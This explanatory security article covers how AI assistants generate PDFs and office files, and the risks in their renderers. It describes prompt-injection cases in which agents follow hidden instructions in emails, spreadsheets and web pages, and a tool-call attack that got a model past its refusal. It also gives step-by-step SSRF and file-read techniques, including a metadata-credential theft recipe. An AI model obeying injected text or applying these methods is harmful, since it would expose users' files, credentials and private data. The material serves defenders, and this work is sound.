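# Sandboxing the document and PDF generators that AI systems use

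## How an AI system produces a document file

Users of AI assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini can ask for a report and, a few minutes later, download it as a PDF, Word document, slide deck or spreadsheet. Anthropic released Claude's version of this feature as a preview in September 2025. The feature was no longer unusual by April 2026, when *You can now easily generate files in Gemini* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced Google's version for every user of the Gemini app. Organisations that run their own assistants have it too. Open WebUI's *Create Documents and Files* describes a self-hosted chat system in which the model builds the file and can put it into the conversation with a download button.

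The language model only outputs text, so a second program, the renderer, has to turn markup, code or data into a finished document. WeasyPrint converts HTML (the markup language of web pages) to PDF. Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on, can print a page to PDF without showing a window, and LibreOffice converts office files from one format to another. Depending on the renderer, a document can load a logo from a web address, load a font from the local disk, or run a script that draws a chart while the page loads.

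That capability becomes a security problem when strangers can influence the text. An attacker can write crafted content, meaning text or data that a later program will treat partly as markup, an address or a command. The renderer then acts on it with whatever access its machine has. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, network addresses and system functions a program can use. How much it helps depends on the attacker's goal, and some damage happens only after the file has left the sandbox.

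### From request to download link

In a hypothetical company, an AI assistant can read the purchasing department's mailbox. A manager has asked three suppliers to quote for the same batch of office chairs. Two quotes are already on file, and the third has just arrived by email with a table of prices, a paragraph on delivery terms and the supplier's logo. The manager asks the assistant for a PDF comparing the three quotes.

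The request goes first to the orchestration layer, the ordinary software that surrounds the model and connects it to tools. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists its inputs and their types. The orchestration layer sends these to the model with the request. The model's reply can contain a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives a value for each input. The orchestration layer parses the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which may then call another tool.

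For the chair quotes, that loop runs at least twice. The model first calls a mail tool, which returns the supplier's email as input. The model then writes the comparison and calls a document tool, which is any service, library or program that an AI system can call to produce a file. The document tool runs the renderer, saves the PDF to storage and returns a link or an identifier. When the manager clicks the link, the browser downloads the file and a PDF viewer, another large program that interprets what it receives, opens it. The final reader may also be software, such as an accounting system that imports the file or a second AI system that summarises it.

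When the model writes the comparison, its input contains the supplier's words as well as the manager's. The supplier's email could include a sentence, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling the assistant to do something the manager never asked for. In an indirect prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a screening system to approve it. Programmers can prevent a similar, long-standing problem in databases by keeping commands and data apart. David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next piece of text and enforces no boundary between instructions and data.

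A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The supplier's email crosses one when it enters the model's input, and text derived from it crosses another when the document tool accepts the model's call. How much the supplier can influence the tool depends on how the developers built it.

### Three designs

The most restrictive arrangement is a fixed template. The application's developers write a page with slots in it, and the model supplies only the text for the slots. *Generate PDFs Using HTML and CSS*, a tutorial from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, shows how a short program can make a certificate this way. The program takes a visitor's name from a parameter in the web address, inserts it into a prepared HTML page, loads the page in a browser without a visible window, and returns the PDF that the browser prints.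 The tutorial does not involve AI, but a model's output could fill the slot in the same way.

The developers control everything the renderer receives except the words in the slot, but only if the code escapes those words. Escaping means rewriting special characters so that a program displays them as text instead of interpreting them. In HTML, for example, the less-than sign that opens every tag becomes a short code, which the browser displays as a less-than sign. Cloudflare's sample skips this step, so a visitor who enters markup instead of a name can add elements to the page. NVD's *CVE-2026-43979 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records the same omission in the PDF export of an AI research assistant.

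Other systems give the model a document tool that accepts a whole page of markup, or the address of one. Cloudflare's */pdf* describes one such service. The caller must supply either `html` or `url`, and can add stylesheets, cookies, extra request headers and login credentials for the page. The service loads the result in a browser and returns the PDF. Cloudflare offers it to any program that needs invoices or reports, and a developer could expose it to a model as a tool. The advantage is that the model can design the layout itself, such as a table comparing the three chair quotes, without needing a template made for it in advance.

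With such a tool, the model controls everything the renderer receives. Escaping all of that input would defeat the tool's purpose, which is to interpret markup. If the model includes the supplier's logo in the page as an image address, the browser will try to fetch whatever is at that address. If instructions in the email have led the model to write more harmful markup, the browser will process that too.

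Anthropic's file creation feature lets the model write and run its own code instead of using a dedicated document tool. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) announced the feature on 9 September 2025 as a preview for some paid plans, and the company made it generally available on paid plans on 21 October. Claude produces the file by writing code and running programs in a "private computer environment". The software developer Willison (2025), in *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter*, examined this environment on launch day. It was a container, a walled-off part of a server with its own files and programs, and it held Ubuntu Linux, Python, Node.js and a command shell. Willison uploaded a 21.9-megabyte database with a one-sentence request, and Claude explored the data and produced a PDF diagram of its tables, though the diagram was not very readable. Anthropic's current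 help page, *Create and edit files with Claude*, lists the feature for free accounts too, with network settings that vary by plan.

Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, which covers the version for developers, shows the individual steps:

1. Claude writes a script to a file in the container and runs it with a shell command.
2. The script calls an ordinary library, such as reportlab for PDFs or python-docx for Word documents, and the library makes the file.
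3. The script, or a further instruction in the same command, puts the file in an output folder that the system created empty for that command.
4. When the command finishes, the system captures the files at the top level of the folder and returns an identifier for each. Anything the script wrote elsewhere stays in the container.
5. The developer's application uses the identifier to download the file.

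Anthropic also supplies ready-made instructions, under the name Skills, for PDF, Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and these run in the same container.

ChatGPT has worked in much the same way. In *OpenAI are quietly adopting skills, now available in ChatGPT and Codex CLI*, Willison (2025) describes obtaining a copy of ChatGPT's instructions for making PDFs. The instructions are to write reportlab code, convert the pages to images, inspect every image, and repeat until the pages look clean. A short report on New Zealand's kākāpō parrots took just over eleven minutes, in part because the model noticed black squares where the font lacked letters with macrons and switched fonts. This inspection loop is relevant to security because a PDF-reading program interprets the draft inside the sandbox before the user's viewer does, and whatever the page displays goes back into the model as input.

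When the model writes the code, that code selects the renderer, prepares its input and sets its options. It can also run any other program in the container. Anyone who can steer the model can therefore influence all of these steps. The developer has no fixed interface at which to check the markup, so protection depends mostly on the limits of the sandbox. This arrangement may still be safer than an "export to PDF" function, because a company that lets a model run arbitrary code has an obvious reason to isolate it, while the export function may well run inside the main application, with the same file and network access.

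### Where harm can occur

The machine that runs the renderer is the nearest target. Crafted content may make the renderer read a private file and print its contents in the PDF, run a command, or use up memory until the service stops. If the renderer shares a machine with the application, that machine may also hold the application's passwords and other customers' documents. Anthropic never shares a sandbox between users, so there is much less to steal, but the container still holds whatever the user uploaded, which for the purchasing manager could include the two earlier quotes.

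Damage can also spread across the network that the renderer can reach. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request of the attacker's choosing, often to an address only the server can reach. *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a page on MDN, the reference site for web developers, gives the example of an application that fetches an image from any address a client supplies. Because the application's server has access to the company's internal network, an outsider can ask it to fetch an internal page they cannot open themselves, as though the page were an image, and the server passes back the response. Even without the response, according to MDN, an attacker may learn something from the status code or from how long the request took.

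If a renderer loads images from addresses in a document, an attacker who controls those addresses can choose where it sends requests and may be able to read the responses in the PDF. In a cloud data centre, the attacker may target the metadata service, which gives a server information about itself, sometimes including credentials. Requests can also send secrets out, because the address in a request to the attacker's own server can include data such as a competitor's prices.

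The file finally reaches the manager's computer, which the renderer's sandbox does not protect. Files can carry active content, meaning parts that make the reader's program act, such as scripts, macros, formulas and automatic links. According to Anthropic, a file downloaded from Claude on a phone opens in the system preview or in a separate app such as Word. Its safety then depends on the app that opens it. Developers can't simply ban active content, because customers ask for some of it. Anthropic, for example, advertises spreadsheets with working formulas.

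### What each party trusts

In security, a program trusts its input when it acts on that input without checking it. The chair comparison involves much trust of this kind, as well as the ordinary human kind.

- The manager trusts the assistant to report the quotes accurately, and will probably open its PDF with less suspicion than an attachment from a stranger, even though a stranger wrote part of it. OpenAI's *Creating and editing documents, spreadsheets, and presentations with ChatGPT Work* advises users to check a file's content, layout, formulas and charts before sharing it. That is sensible, but a script or an automatic link need not be visible on the page.
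- The two earlier suppliers trust the company to keep their prices from competitors. Those prices may be in the model's input at the moment it reads the third supplier's email.
- The model receives the manager's request and the supplier's email as one run of text, and may act on instructions in either.
- The orchestration layer relies on the form of a tool call. As Ananto and colleagues point out, a call that fits the schema can still carry an attacker's value.
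- The renderer trusts its caller. fpdf2's *Security*, the security page of a PDF library for Python, is frank about this: the library works on the content and references it receives, and the application has to validate untrusted input and restrict access to files and the network.
- Servers on the internal network may answer the renderer's requests merely because they come from inside.
- The PDF viewer interprets the finished file, whoever influenced its contents.

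David C relays a rule for such systems that while a model processes information from a party, it should have only that party's privileges. On a strict reading, the assistant loses every privileged tool once the supplier's email is in its input. The manager still needs the PDF, so the document tool must be one the company could let the supplier operate directly.

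## How hostile text reaches the document tool

The chair supplier can only write text and send it. The company's own software has to carry that text to the document tool's renderer, and several ordinary features of an assistant will do that.

### Routes of entry

The shortest route starts with the user, who types markup into a prompt. The application then places that markup in the page it sends to the renderer. In the AI research assistant mentioned earlier, a research query containing HTML could reach WeasyPrint during PDF export, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-43979*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. A hosted service needs protection from its own users because they are customers, and the server and the network behind it belong to someone else. Hostile text can also be pasted in, as when the manager copies a paragraph from the supplier's email into the chat and the supplier's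 words become part of the manager's request.

Hostile text can also come from an email, a web page or an attached file that the model reads. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes an attack that the researcher Adam Logue published in October 2025. A user asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a spreadsheet, but white text spread over several sheets contains instructions to do something else. Logue used this to extract recent emails through Copilot's support for Mermaid, a language for describing diagrams in text, so the injected instructions reached a renderer. The security company Proofpoint found services for making malicious emails and PDFs advertised from about $150 a month, according to eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. The advertisements are not evidence that the services work.

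The output of one tool can become the input of another. *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) describes an agent that researchers at the security company Snyk built on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini with two tools. One fetched web pages, and the other, markdownify-mcp, converted pages or local files to a simple text format. The researchers asked the agent to fetch a page they controlled. The page had a hidden paragraph with instructions to convert a private system file, attach the contents to a web address and fetch that address, and the model followed them. markdownify-mcp's maintainers accepted fixes in May 2025. gpt-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even then, so the demonstration is better evidence about the tools than about how current models behave.

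Snyk also points out that injected text can alter a later tool call that the user asked for, instead of triggering an extra one. This is a problem for document tools because the manager expects the assistant to make a PDF, so the call itself gives no reason for suspicion.

Then there are the fields that nobody regards as content:

- **Titles.** GCVE's *GHSA-F776-FP4W-266C* (2026) describes a flaw in Open WebUI's PDF export. A penetration tester put an image element in the title of a chat, and the server contacted the address in it. The tester found no way to read the responses, which would have left an attacker with only their timing to go on. The developers fixed the flaw in February 2025 by escaping the title, message content, role, model name and date.
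- **Notes.** InvoiceShelf is an ordinary invoicing program. Before version 2.2.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34365* (2026), it passed HTML from the notes on an estimate straight to a PDF renderer called Dompdf, which fetched any remote resource that the markup named. The supplier's paragraph on delivery terms could play the same part, and no AI model need be involved.
- **Subject lines.** Cline, an open-source coding tool, used Claude to sort bug reports, and the prompt included each report's title. A crafted title could make Claude run commands, as Willison (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains. Anyone with a GitHub account could have done this between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026, according to adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, the original account of the attack.
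- **Document metadata.** The security firm Bowbridge gives an example, which SecurityWeek relays, of an agent that had to find the cheapest of several supplier quotes. One quote carried a hidden instruction in its metadata. Turrin, in *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, describes a published banking report whose metadata told AI systems to promote a particular company. Turrin judged that it had fooled two of four chatbots. Claude gave that company as its answer too, but warned about the hidden instruction.
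- **File names.** spire-pdf-mcp-server is a document tool with a designated folder for its PDFs. VulDB's *eiceblue spire-pdf-mcp-server 0.1.1 Path Traversal* explains that it also accepts paths leading out of that folder, so a caller can create PDFs elsewhere on the disk or read existing ones. When Spain's national cybersecurity institute published INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7315* (2026) in April, the project had not responded to the report. In some converters an input can even carry a system command, as in GitLab's *CVE-2025-58358* (2025).

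### What a well-formed call proves

The supplier's words reach the document tool as values in a tool call. A title fits the schema whether the manager or the supplier chose it.

Ananto and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an attack they call Repeat-After-Me. The attacker writes a complete tool call in the format the orchestration layer recognises, then asks the model to repeat it word for word. The layer cannot distinguish a call the model composed from one it copied, so it runs the tool. The researchers reproduced the attack on six orchestration layers, including LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI.

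Their LangGraph test used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with two dummy tools and an instruction to decline dangerous requests. The model at first refused to call a tool named `launch_missiles`. The researchers then described the call as hypothetical and asked for only the quoted text. The model produced the call, and LangGraph ran the dummy tool with the exact distance the researchers had written. The model refused again, but only after the tool had returned. A stronger model might well have refused throughout, but there would still have been no check between its output and the tool.

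### How many tools check their inputs

Whether this matters in practice depends on what the tools do with bad values. Ananto and colleagues tested MCP servers, including the Spire PDF server. MCP servers are programs that offer tools to AI systems through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024.

The testing system ToFu starts from each tool's description, which the model uses to learn what the tool is for. If the description limits a tool to reading files in a workspace, then reading a file elsewhere is a security bug, even if the tool returns normally. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads the description, selects suitable checks from a collection of 74, and specifies how the tool should handle a bad value, which is often to reject it. It also writes some starting inputs, which an automated tester varies for 60 seconds per tool while keeping every call valid under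 the schema.

In Python servers, ToFu could record the files a tool opened, the commands it ran and the network connections it made. It could not do this in JavaScript servers, so there it relied mainly on the tool's reply and flagged any tool that accepted a hostile value and reported success when it should have refused. ToFu did not use GPT-4.1 to decide whether a tool had failed.

This produced 508 candidate bugs. The researchers reviewed them by hand, discarded 103 that were not vulnerabilities and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 distinct bugs. Because one bug can affect several tools, these bugs affected 343 of the 3,405 tools (about 10%), on 118 of the 273 servers (about 43%).

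The failure rate among tools that actually ran is probably higher than 10%, nearer a fifth. The 10% is a share of all 3,405 tools that the researchers extracted from the servers' code, but a full run executed only about 1,500 of them.

However, the 43% may be too high for MCP servers in general. A server counted towards the 273 only if at least one of its tools returned success on a hostile input, so a server that rejected every such input would have dropped out. The researchers started with 1,404 Python and JavaScript projects that offered tools and had at least ten stars on GitHub, but most would not build or run without outside accounts and services. Servers for Google Workspace and the publishing system Sitecore were among the 273, but only one tool on each ever succeeded, so the study provides little evidence about tools behind a company login.

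The bugs vary in severity. Three were command injections, seven were cases of SSRF, and 64 were path traversals, in which a tool reads or writes outside its permitted folder. Another 58 let an attacker insert line breaks into log files, which is often minor. In the largest class, reflected output (115 bugs), the tool returned markup from its input without escaping it. That may be harmless in a plain text window, but an HTML renderer would make the markup part of the page.

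### Two tools that opened the wrong pages

One of ToFu's candidates was `screenshot-page`, a tool that opens a URL in a browser and returns a screenshot. It does nearly the same job as an HTML-to-PDF service. According to its description, the URL should point to a web page, but the server checked only that the text was formatted as a URL.

Addresses can also refer to local files. When ToFu supplied such an address, the browser opened a file on the server's disk, and the tool returned a screenshot and a success message. Ananto and colleagues repeated the call by hand and found that the tool could show any file the server's user account could read. When given a folder, it listed the contents. The tool also applied saved login cookies by default to the pages it opened, and it could take screenshots of services on the private network.

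A tool that accepts only ordinary web addresses can still be exploited. mcp-webresearch, a tool server that lets a model browse the web, checked the protocol at the start of each address but, as NVD's *CVE-2026-65056* (2026) explains, not where the address led. An attacker could use prompt injection to send the server's browser to an internal page or a cloud metadata service, and the tool would return the page, including any credentials on it, to the model. VulnCheck's *mcp webresearch server side request forgery in visit page* credits George Chen with the discovery, lists version 0.1.7 and earlier as vulnerable, and rates the flaw 8.3 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81093* (2026), published five weeks later, describes the same mistake in another MCP tool.

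If a document tool made the same mistake, the supplier would still need a way to get the PDF, unless the markup also sent the page's contents out directly.

### The confused deputy

In both cases, a program used access that the attacker lacked to do what the attacker wanted. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. The article describes a compiler at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

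According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from both the company and the user but no way to specify which it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files in the folder exposed. Hardy preferred to replace file names with capabilities, which both identify a file and grant the right to use it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would then have had to give it a capability to write to that file, which the user did not have.

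A renderer that loads images is in much the same position as the compiler. The company gives it access to the disk and the network, but the text of the page determines which file or address it opens. Under Hardy's principle, a document tool would accept only references to images that the application had already approved for that document.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal condition for AI agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. A confused-deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a resource t even though

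(user, t) ∉ R and (agent, t) ∈ R.

For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an assistant that does have access for everyone's salary. The assistant should act with the employee's permissions instead of its own. That rule would not be enough for the chair quotes. The manager is probably allowed to read the two earlier quotes, so the assistant could still read them with the manager's permissions, but the supplier must not obtain them. For a document tool, the renderer's permissions should be compared with those of whoever shaped the text.

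The server that receives a tool call usually cannot check whether the call matches what the user authorised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who authorises an assistant to summarise invoices. One message contains a payment request. The assistant passes the request to a second agent that handles finance but does not pass on the read-only restriction, and the payment tool receives a valid credential. The payment service can confirm which program is calling, but not that a stranger's message prompted the call.

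The attacker also does not need to know much about the system. In an ordinary SSRF attack, the attacker has to work out which parameter holds the address and what format it takes. *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that an attacker who goes through a language model can describe the goal in plain language and let the model construct the request.

### What the chair supplier can influence

The supplier sent one email containing a quote. Suppose it also has an attachment, as such emails often do. Depending on the assistant's design, any of the following might reach the renderer.

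| What the supplier chooses | Where it may go | What a careless tool could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Company and sender name | Column heading in the comparison | Interpret markup in the name |
| Subject line | Title or file name of the PDF | Interpret markup, or save the file in the wrong folder |
| Product names and prices | Table cells | Interpret markup, or create a live formula in a spreadsheet |
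| Delivery terms, with any hidden text | The model's input, then a paragraph of the PDF | Act on a call that the hidden text has altered |
| Logo | Image address in the page | Request an internal address |
| Link to a product page | A web tool, whose output returns to the model | Load more material that the supplier controls |
| Attachment's file name | A storage path or a conversion command | Read another file, or run a command |
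| Attachment's title, author and keywords | The model's input, or the new PDF's properties | Copy markup or instructions into the next document |
| Quote number and date | Page footer | Interpret markup where the developer expected digits |

The manager, reading the email, would see perhaps half of this.

### Would a better model refuse?

Better models are more likely to notice a hidden instruction and ignore it, so developers have good reason to use them. But many of the attacks in the table contain no instruction for the model to refuse.

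A supplier's email may include a logo address that appears to be on the supplier's own website. If the manager wants the logo in the comparison, a well-behaved model includes it. The renderer finds out which machine the address leads to only when it looks up the name, and that machine may be inside the company. A filter that searches the email for suspicious instructions won't catch this because the email contains none.

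A model can also help an attacker by copying text accurately. If a product name contains characters that a browser reads as a tag, a careful model may copy them exactly, because changing a product's name in a price comparison would be an error. The copy is dangerous only when a program interprets the tag. A model that resists every injected instruction can therefore still pass hostile text to the document tool. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection and unsafe handling of a model's output as separate problems. They relate the first to the confused deputy and the second to weaknesses such as missing escaping.

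In some systems, hostile text can reach the document tool without passing through the model, so even a very cautious model has no chance to refuse it. Open WebUI's exporter, for example, took the chat title from the export request and inserted it into the page with ordinary code.

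## What HTML-to-PDF renderers fetch, read and run

An HTML-to-PDF renderer does much of what a web browser does. It reads the markup, loads whatever the markup refers to, lays out the page and draws it to a file instead of a screen. Dompdf's *Usage*, the manual for the PHP library that InvoiceShelf used, tells developers to "think of Dompdf as a web browser" when they refer to images.

A renderer differs from the manager's browser in where it runs. The browser opens a hostile page on the manager's laptop, and browser makers have spent decades limiting what a stranger's page can reach from there. A renderer opens the page on a server, often inside the company's network, and may treat it as the developer's own work.

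### Parsing the markup

The renderer first turns the text into a tree of elements, such as a table with rows and an image in one cell. This step is mostly harmless, but some renderers interpret certain elements in ways that no browser would.

The Python library pdfkit, a wrapper for the command-line converter wkhtmltopdf, lets whoever writes a page configure the renderer. When an application gives it a page as a string, pdfkit looks for meta tags (normally invisible notes about a page) whose names start with a particular prefix, and passes their values to wkhtmltopdf as command-line options. Developers can use this to set the paper size. CSIRT.SK (2025), the Slovak government's incident response team, used it to switch on access to local files and read a system file.

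Dompdf can also run PHP code embedded in the page, though this option is off by default. PT Swarm, a research team at the security company Positive Technologies, tested Dompdf with the option on for *Blind trust*, its study of seven PDF libraries. The researchers put a system command in the markup, and the server ran it.

Some old HTML attributes set a page's appearance, such as its background image, and WeasyPrint has an option to translate them into CSS, the language of style sheets. Before version 69.0 it did not escape the values, so a crafted attribute could add further CSS, including addresses for the server to request, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-49452*. A developer who had stripped every image and style sheet out of untrusted HTML might easily have left such an attribute in.

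### Resolving and fetching references

The renderer then looks for everything the page refers to and works out each item's full address. These items include images, style sheets, fonts, frames (which display another page inside the current one) and backgrounds. PT Swarm got the PHP library mPDF to send the same kind of request in three ways: with an ordinary image, a form button that has a picture on it, and a CSS background. SVG images, which are written in markup, can contain references of their own.

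The renderer completes a relative address using the location of the page, so `img/logo.png` can refer to a file on a website or on the server's disk, depending on how the application loaded the page.

WeasyPrint passes these addresses to a function called the URL fetcher, which by default opens both web addresses and local files. WeasyPrint's documentation warns that a hostile page can use this to find out whether a file exists and to embed it in the PDF. The page can also name a special Unix file that never ends, such as /dev/urandom, so that rendering never finishes. WeasyPrint stops waiting for a web request after ten seconds, but it has no time limit for local files.

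Developers can replace the fetcher with one that refuses local files and internal addresses, but this only works if every request goes through it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Weasyprint package* describes a flaw in how WeasyPrint handled redirects, which are replies that send a program to a different address. An attacker's server at an address the fetcher allowed could redirect the request to an internal one, and the underlying Python library followed the redirect without checking the new address.

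Dompdf had a similar gap in its limit on local files. By default, it reads only files inside its own folder. OSV's *GHSA-cx96-42px-69fm* (2026) describes how an attacker could bypass this limit by putting the path to an image outside that folder in an SVG, then embedding the SVG in the page as encoded text. Dompdf misread the path when it checked the SVG, then passed the SVG to a second library without specifying the permitted folder. The second library read the image file, and Dompdf put it in the PDF. Version 3.1.6 fixed this in July 2026. The same month, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55554* (2026) recorded a simpler mistake in the same limit. Dompdf compared only the beginnings of paths, so permission to read `/var/www` also covered `/var/www_backup`.

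### Decoding what came back

A renderer has to decode the files it fetches, and it may have a dozen decoders for image and font formats. WeasyPrint passed image data to Pillow, a Python imaging library, without restricting the format. If the data was Encapsulated PostScript and the server had Ghostscript installed, Pillow started Ghostscript to draw it. PostScript is a programming language, so an attacker could supply a program as an image and Ghostscript would run it. According to GitLab, this could let the attacker run code on the server, and it was the only flaw that a 2026 penetration test of WeasyPrint rated as high severity. Pillow identifies a format from the data, not the file name, so the supplier's logo could exploit this kind of flaw and still look normal in the markup.

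In 2022 researchers also found a flaw in how Dompdf handled fonts. It saved a font from the web under the file extension in the font's address. An attacker could therefore supply a "font" whose name ended in `.php` and, if Dompdf saved it in a folder that the web server made public, run it as a PHP script by visiting the saved file's address. At the time, Snyk counted nearly 50 million installations of Dompdf from PHP's main package site. Dompdf's maintainers rate the flaw as critical and say version 1.2.1 fixed it.

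### Running scripts

Chromium and wkhtmltopdf also run JavaScript while the page loads. Developers use this for charts, and a model that designs its own report may do the same. A hostile script can build URLs as it runs, send many requests, and in some cases read the responses and forward them to the attacker.

WeasyPrint's developers wrote their own layout engine in Python instead of building on a browser engine, according to its manual page. The renderer therefore has no JavaScript interpreter, but it still fetches and decodes the resources a document uses.

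Browser engines also need constant security updates, and wkhtmltopdf gets none. Its engine, QtWebKit, has had no support since 2015, and the wkhtmltopdf code repository has been read-only since 2023, according to the documentation of Catalyst::View::Wkhtmltopdf, a Perl add-on that uses the tool. The project's download page warns that untrusted HTML can lead to "complete takeover of the server". PT Swarm still finds versions older than the 2020 release in common use.

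### Laying out pages and writing the file

By the layout stage the renderer has all its inputs, and the main danger is that it never finishes. WeasyPrint puts no limit on numbers in CSS, so an enormous page or font size can use up memory or produce a huge file. Crafted pages can also trigger endless loops. WeasyPrint's developers point out that limiting the length of the HTML is not enough, because even a small document can take very long to render. They also list some minor leaks, for example that the finished layout can reveal which fonts the server has and that the rendering time may reveal something about its firewall.

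An attacker can also exploit the step that writes the PDF, because a PDF can carry other files as attachments. The renderer copies an attachment's bytes unchanged instead of decoding them as an image, so the attachment can be any type of file, including a password file. NVD's *CVE-2024-28184 Detail* records that WeasyPrint 61.0 could attach any file or web response to a PDF even if the developer's fetcher was set to block it. Version 61.2 fixed that, but one of the 2026 advisories describes a nearly identical mistake in another output option, which embeds metadata files.

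Fixes also take time to reach servers. In December 2026 Debian, a Linux distribution that many servers run, listed the WeasyPrint packages in its bookworm and trixie releases as vulnerable to four known flaws, including the one involving old HTML attributes. The newer version in Debian's development branches fixed all four.

### What each engine allows by default

Renderers differ considerably in how many of these steps they perform. The table gives their defaults in a server application. All the engines take HTML except pdfmake, a JavaScript library that takes a structured description of the document.

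| Engine | Fetches remote resources | Reads local files | Runs scripts in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headless Chromium (the browser without a window) | Yes | If the page is itself a local file | Yes, JavaScript |
| wkhtmltopdf | Yes | No in newer versions | Yes, JavaScript |
| WeasyPrint | Yes | Yes | No |
| mPDF | Yes | Yes, images | No |
| Dompdf | No | Only in its own folder | No, and embedded PHP is off |
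| OpenPDF | Yes | Yes, images | No |
| pdfmake 0.3 on a server | Yes | Yes, images | No |

Applications can change a renderer's defaults. By default, wkhtmltopdf refuses to read local files, which also blocks the application's own style sheets and logos. *How to fix "Exit with code 1 due to network error"*, a note by the web development company makandra, says that many set-ups will need to switch local access back on. InvoiceShelf fetched remote images through Dompdf, so something in InvoiceShelf must have turned remote fetching on.

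Chromium doesn't let an ordinary web page display files from the disk, but a page opened from the disk can display them. An easy way for a program to give Chromium a string of HTML is to save it as a temporary file and open that. The developer may never notice that this gives the HTML access to local files. Morell (2026), in *Apryse module SSRF & LFI*, found that a commercial converter from the software company Apryse loads HTML this way. A frame in the submitted HTML could then display a system file, or a page from the internal network, in the PDF.

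Apryse did not recognise this as a vulnerability, and the latest version Morell tested, from January 2026, behaved the same way. Apryse's *Security best practices for Web/HTML to PDF* states that when a page is opened from disk, the browser treats the entire file system as belonging to the same site, and only operating-system permissions limit what the page can read. Apryse suggests serving the page from a small local web server instead. That would stop the page from reading other files, but a frame could still load internal web pages.

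### Blind and readable SSRF

When an attacker makes a renderer request an internal address, the attack is called readable SSRF if the response appears in the PDF and blind SSRF if the attacker can't see the response.

PT Swarm used snappy, a PHP wrapper for wkhtmltopdf, to render a page containing an image and a frame. The renderer requested the image's address but drew nothing, because the response was not a picture. For the frame, it printed the text of the response in the PDF. The image pointed to an address on the server itself and the frame to a public test site, but PT Swarm attributes the different behaviour to the type of element.

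Blind SSRF is less serious but can still do harm, because an internal service may act on a request even if nobody reads the reply. SSRF is also blind only when the renderer can't draw the response. If the internal address returns an image, such as a chart from a sales dashboard or a passport scan, the image appears in the PDF.

Readable SSRF can also fail when a website sends a header that forbids other pages from framing it, because the frame then stays empty.

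### From a frame to cloud credentials

The metadata service is the usual example of what readable SSRF can expose. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), its address is 169.254.169.254, which works only from the virtual server itself. A company can give the server a role, a set of permissions that lets programs on it open storage or databases without a stored password. Those programs get temporary credentials for the role from the metadata service.

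Verity, in *Hunting for SSRF Bugs in PDF Generators*, sets out the attack as a penetration tester would carry it out:

1. The tester gets a frame into the page. Its address is the part of the metadata service that names the server's role.
2. The renderer requests that address. Because the request comes from the server, the service returns the name.
3. The renderer prints the name in the PDF, where the tester reads it.
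4. The tester submits a second document, this time with the role's name added to the address in the frame.
5. The second PDF contains an access key. Until it expires, anyone who has it can use the role's permissions, potentially from a computer outside the company.

The attack depends on the first version of the metadata service, which answers any plain request. The damage depends on the role. Verity's firm, Black Hills Information Security, has also often found passwords in the start-up scripts that the service returns.

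In a real assessment on AWS, Verity's PDF at first came back empty. A document with ten copies of the frame worked, and the role's name appeared on all ten pages. Verity guessed that the extra frames kept the renderer busy long enough for the response to arrive, but delaying the page with JavaScript had no effect, and Verity could not explain why. A blank page from a single attempt therefore doesn't show that the server is safe.

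On a public document service, the attacker is the user and downloads both PDFs. The attack is harder for the chair supplier because the manager gets the files. The supplier would have to receive one comparison, read the role's name in it, and then arrange for a second comparison. An assistant that emails its reports to suppliers would remove most of that difficulty.

A script might get around this by sending the response straight to the attacker. However, browsers let a script read a response from another site only if that site permits it, so the method works against only some internal services.

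### Responses that leave as attachments

Pepe (2026), in *CVE-2026-26801*, found another way, besides frames, for an attacker to read the response to an SSRF request. It affects pdfmake, which developers download about 1.5 million times a week. Since version 0.3.0, pdfmake has been able to load images, fonts and attachments from web addresses. It checked only that the address began with `http://` or `https://`.

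Images and fonts gave Pepe only blind SSRF, because pdfmake could not parse the response as an image or font and stopped with an error. Attachments exposed the response itself. One part of the document description makes pdfmake download a URL and keep the raw response in memory under that URL. Another part attaches an item from memory to the PDF. If both name the same URL, the response leaves the server as an attachment in the PDF.

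Pepe tried this against an imitation of the AWS metadata service. The resulting PDF had an invoice number on its page and a set of credentials attached, which somebody looking only at the page would not have noticed. The document description can also set headers for some requests, which may be enough to make an internal service that trusts a particular header accept them.

Version 0.3.6 lets developers supply a function that approves or refuses each address. Without one, pdfmake logs a warning on servers but still fetches everything, so that existing applications keep working. This is a particular problem for AI systems because pdfmake accepts JSON, the format that models commonly use for tool calls, so a developer could easily pass a model's output straight to it. The model, or anyone who has influenced it, would then control the attachment fields as well as the text.

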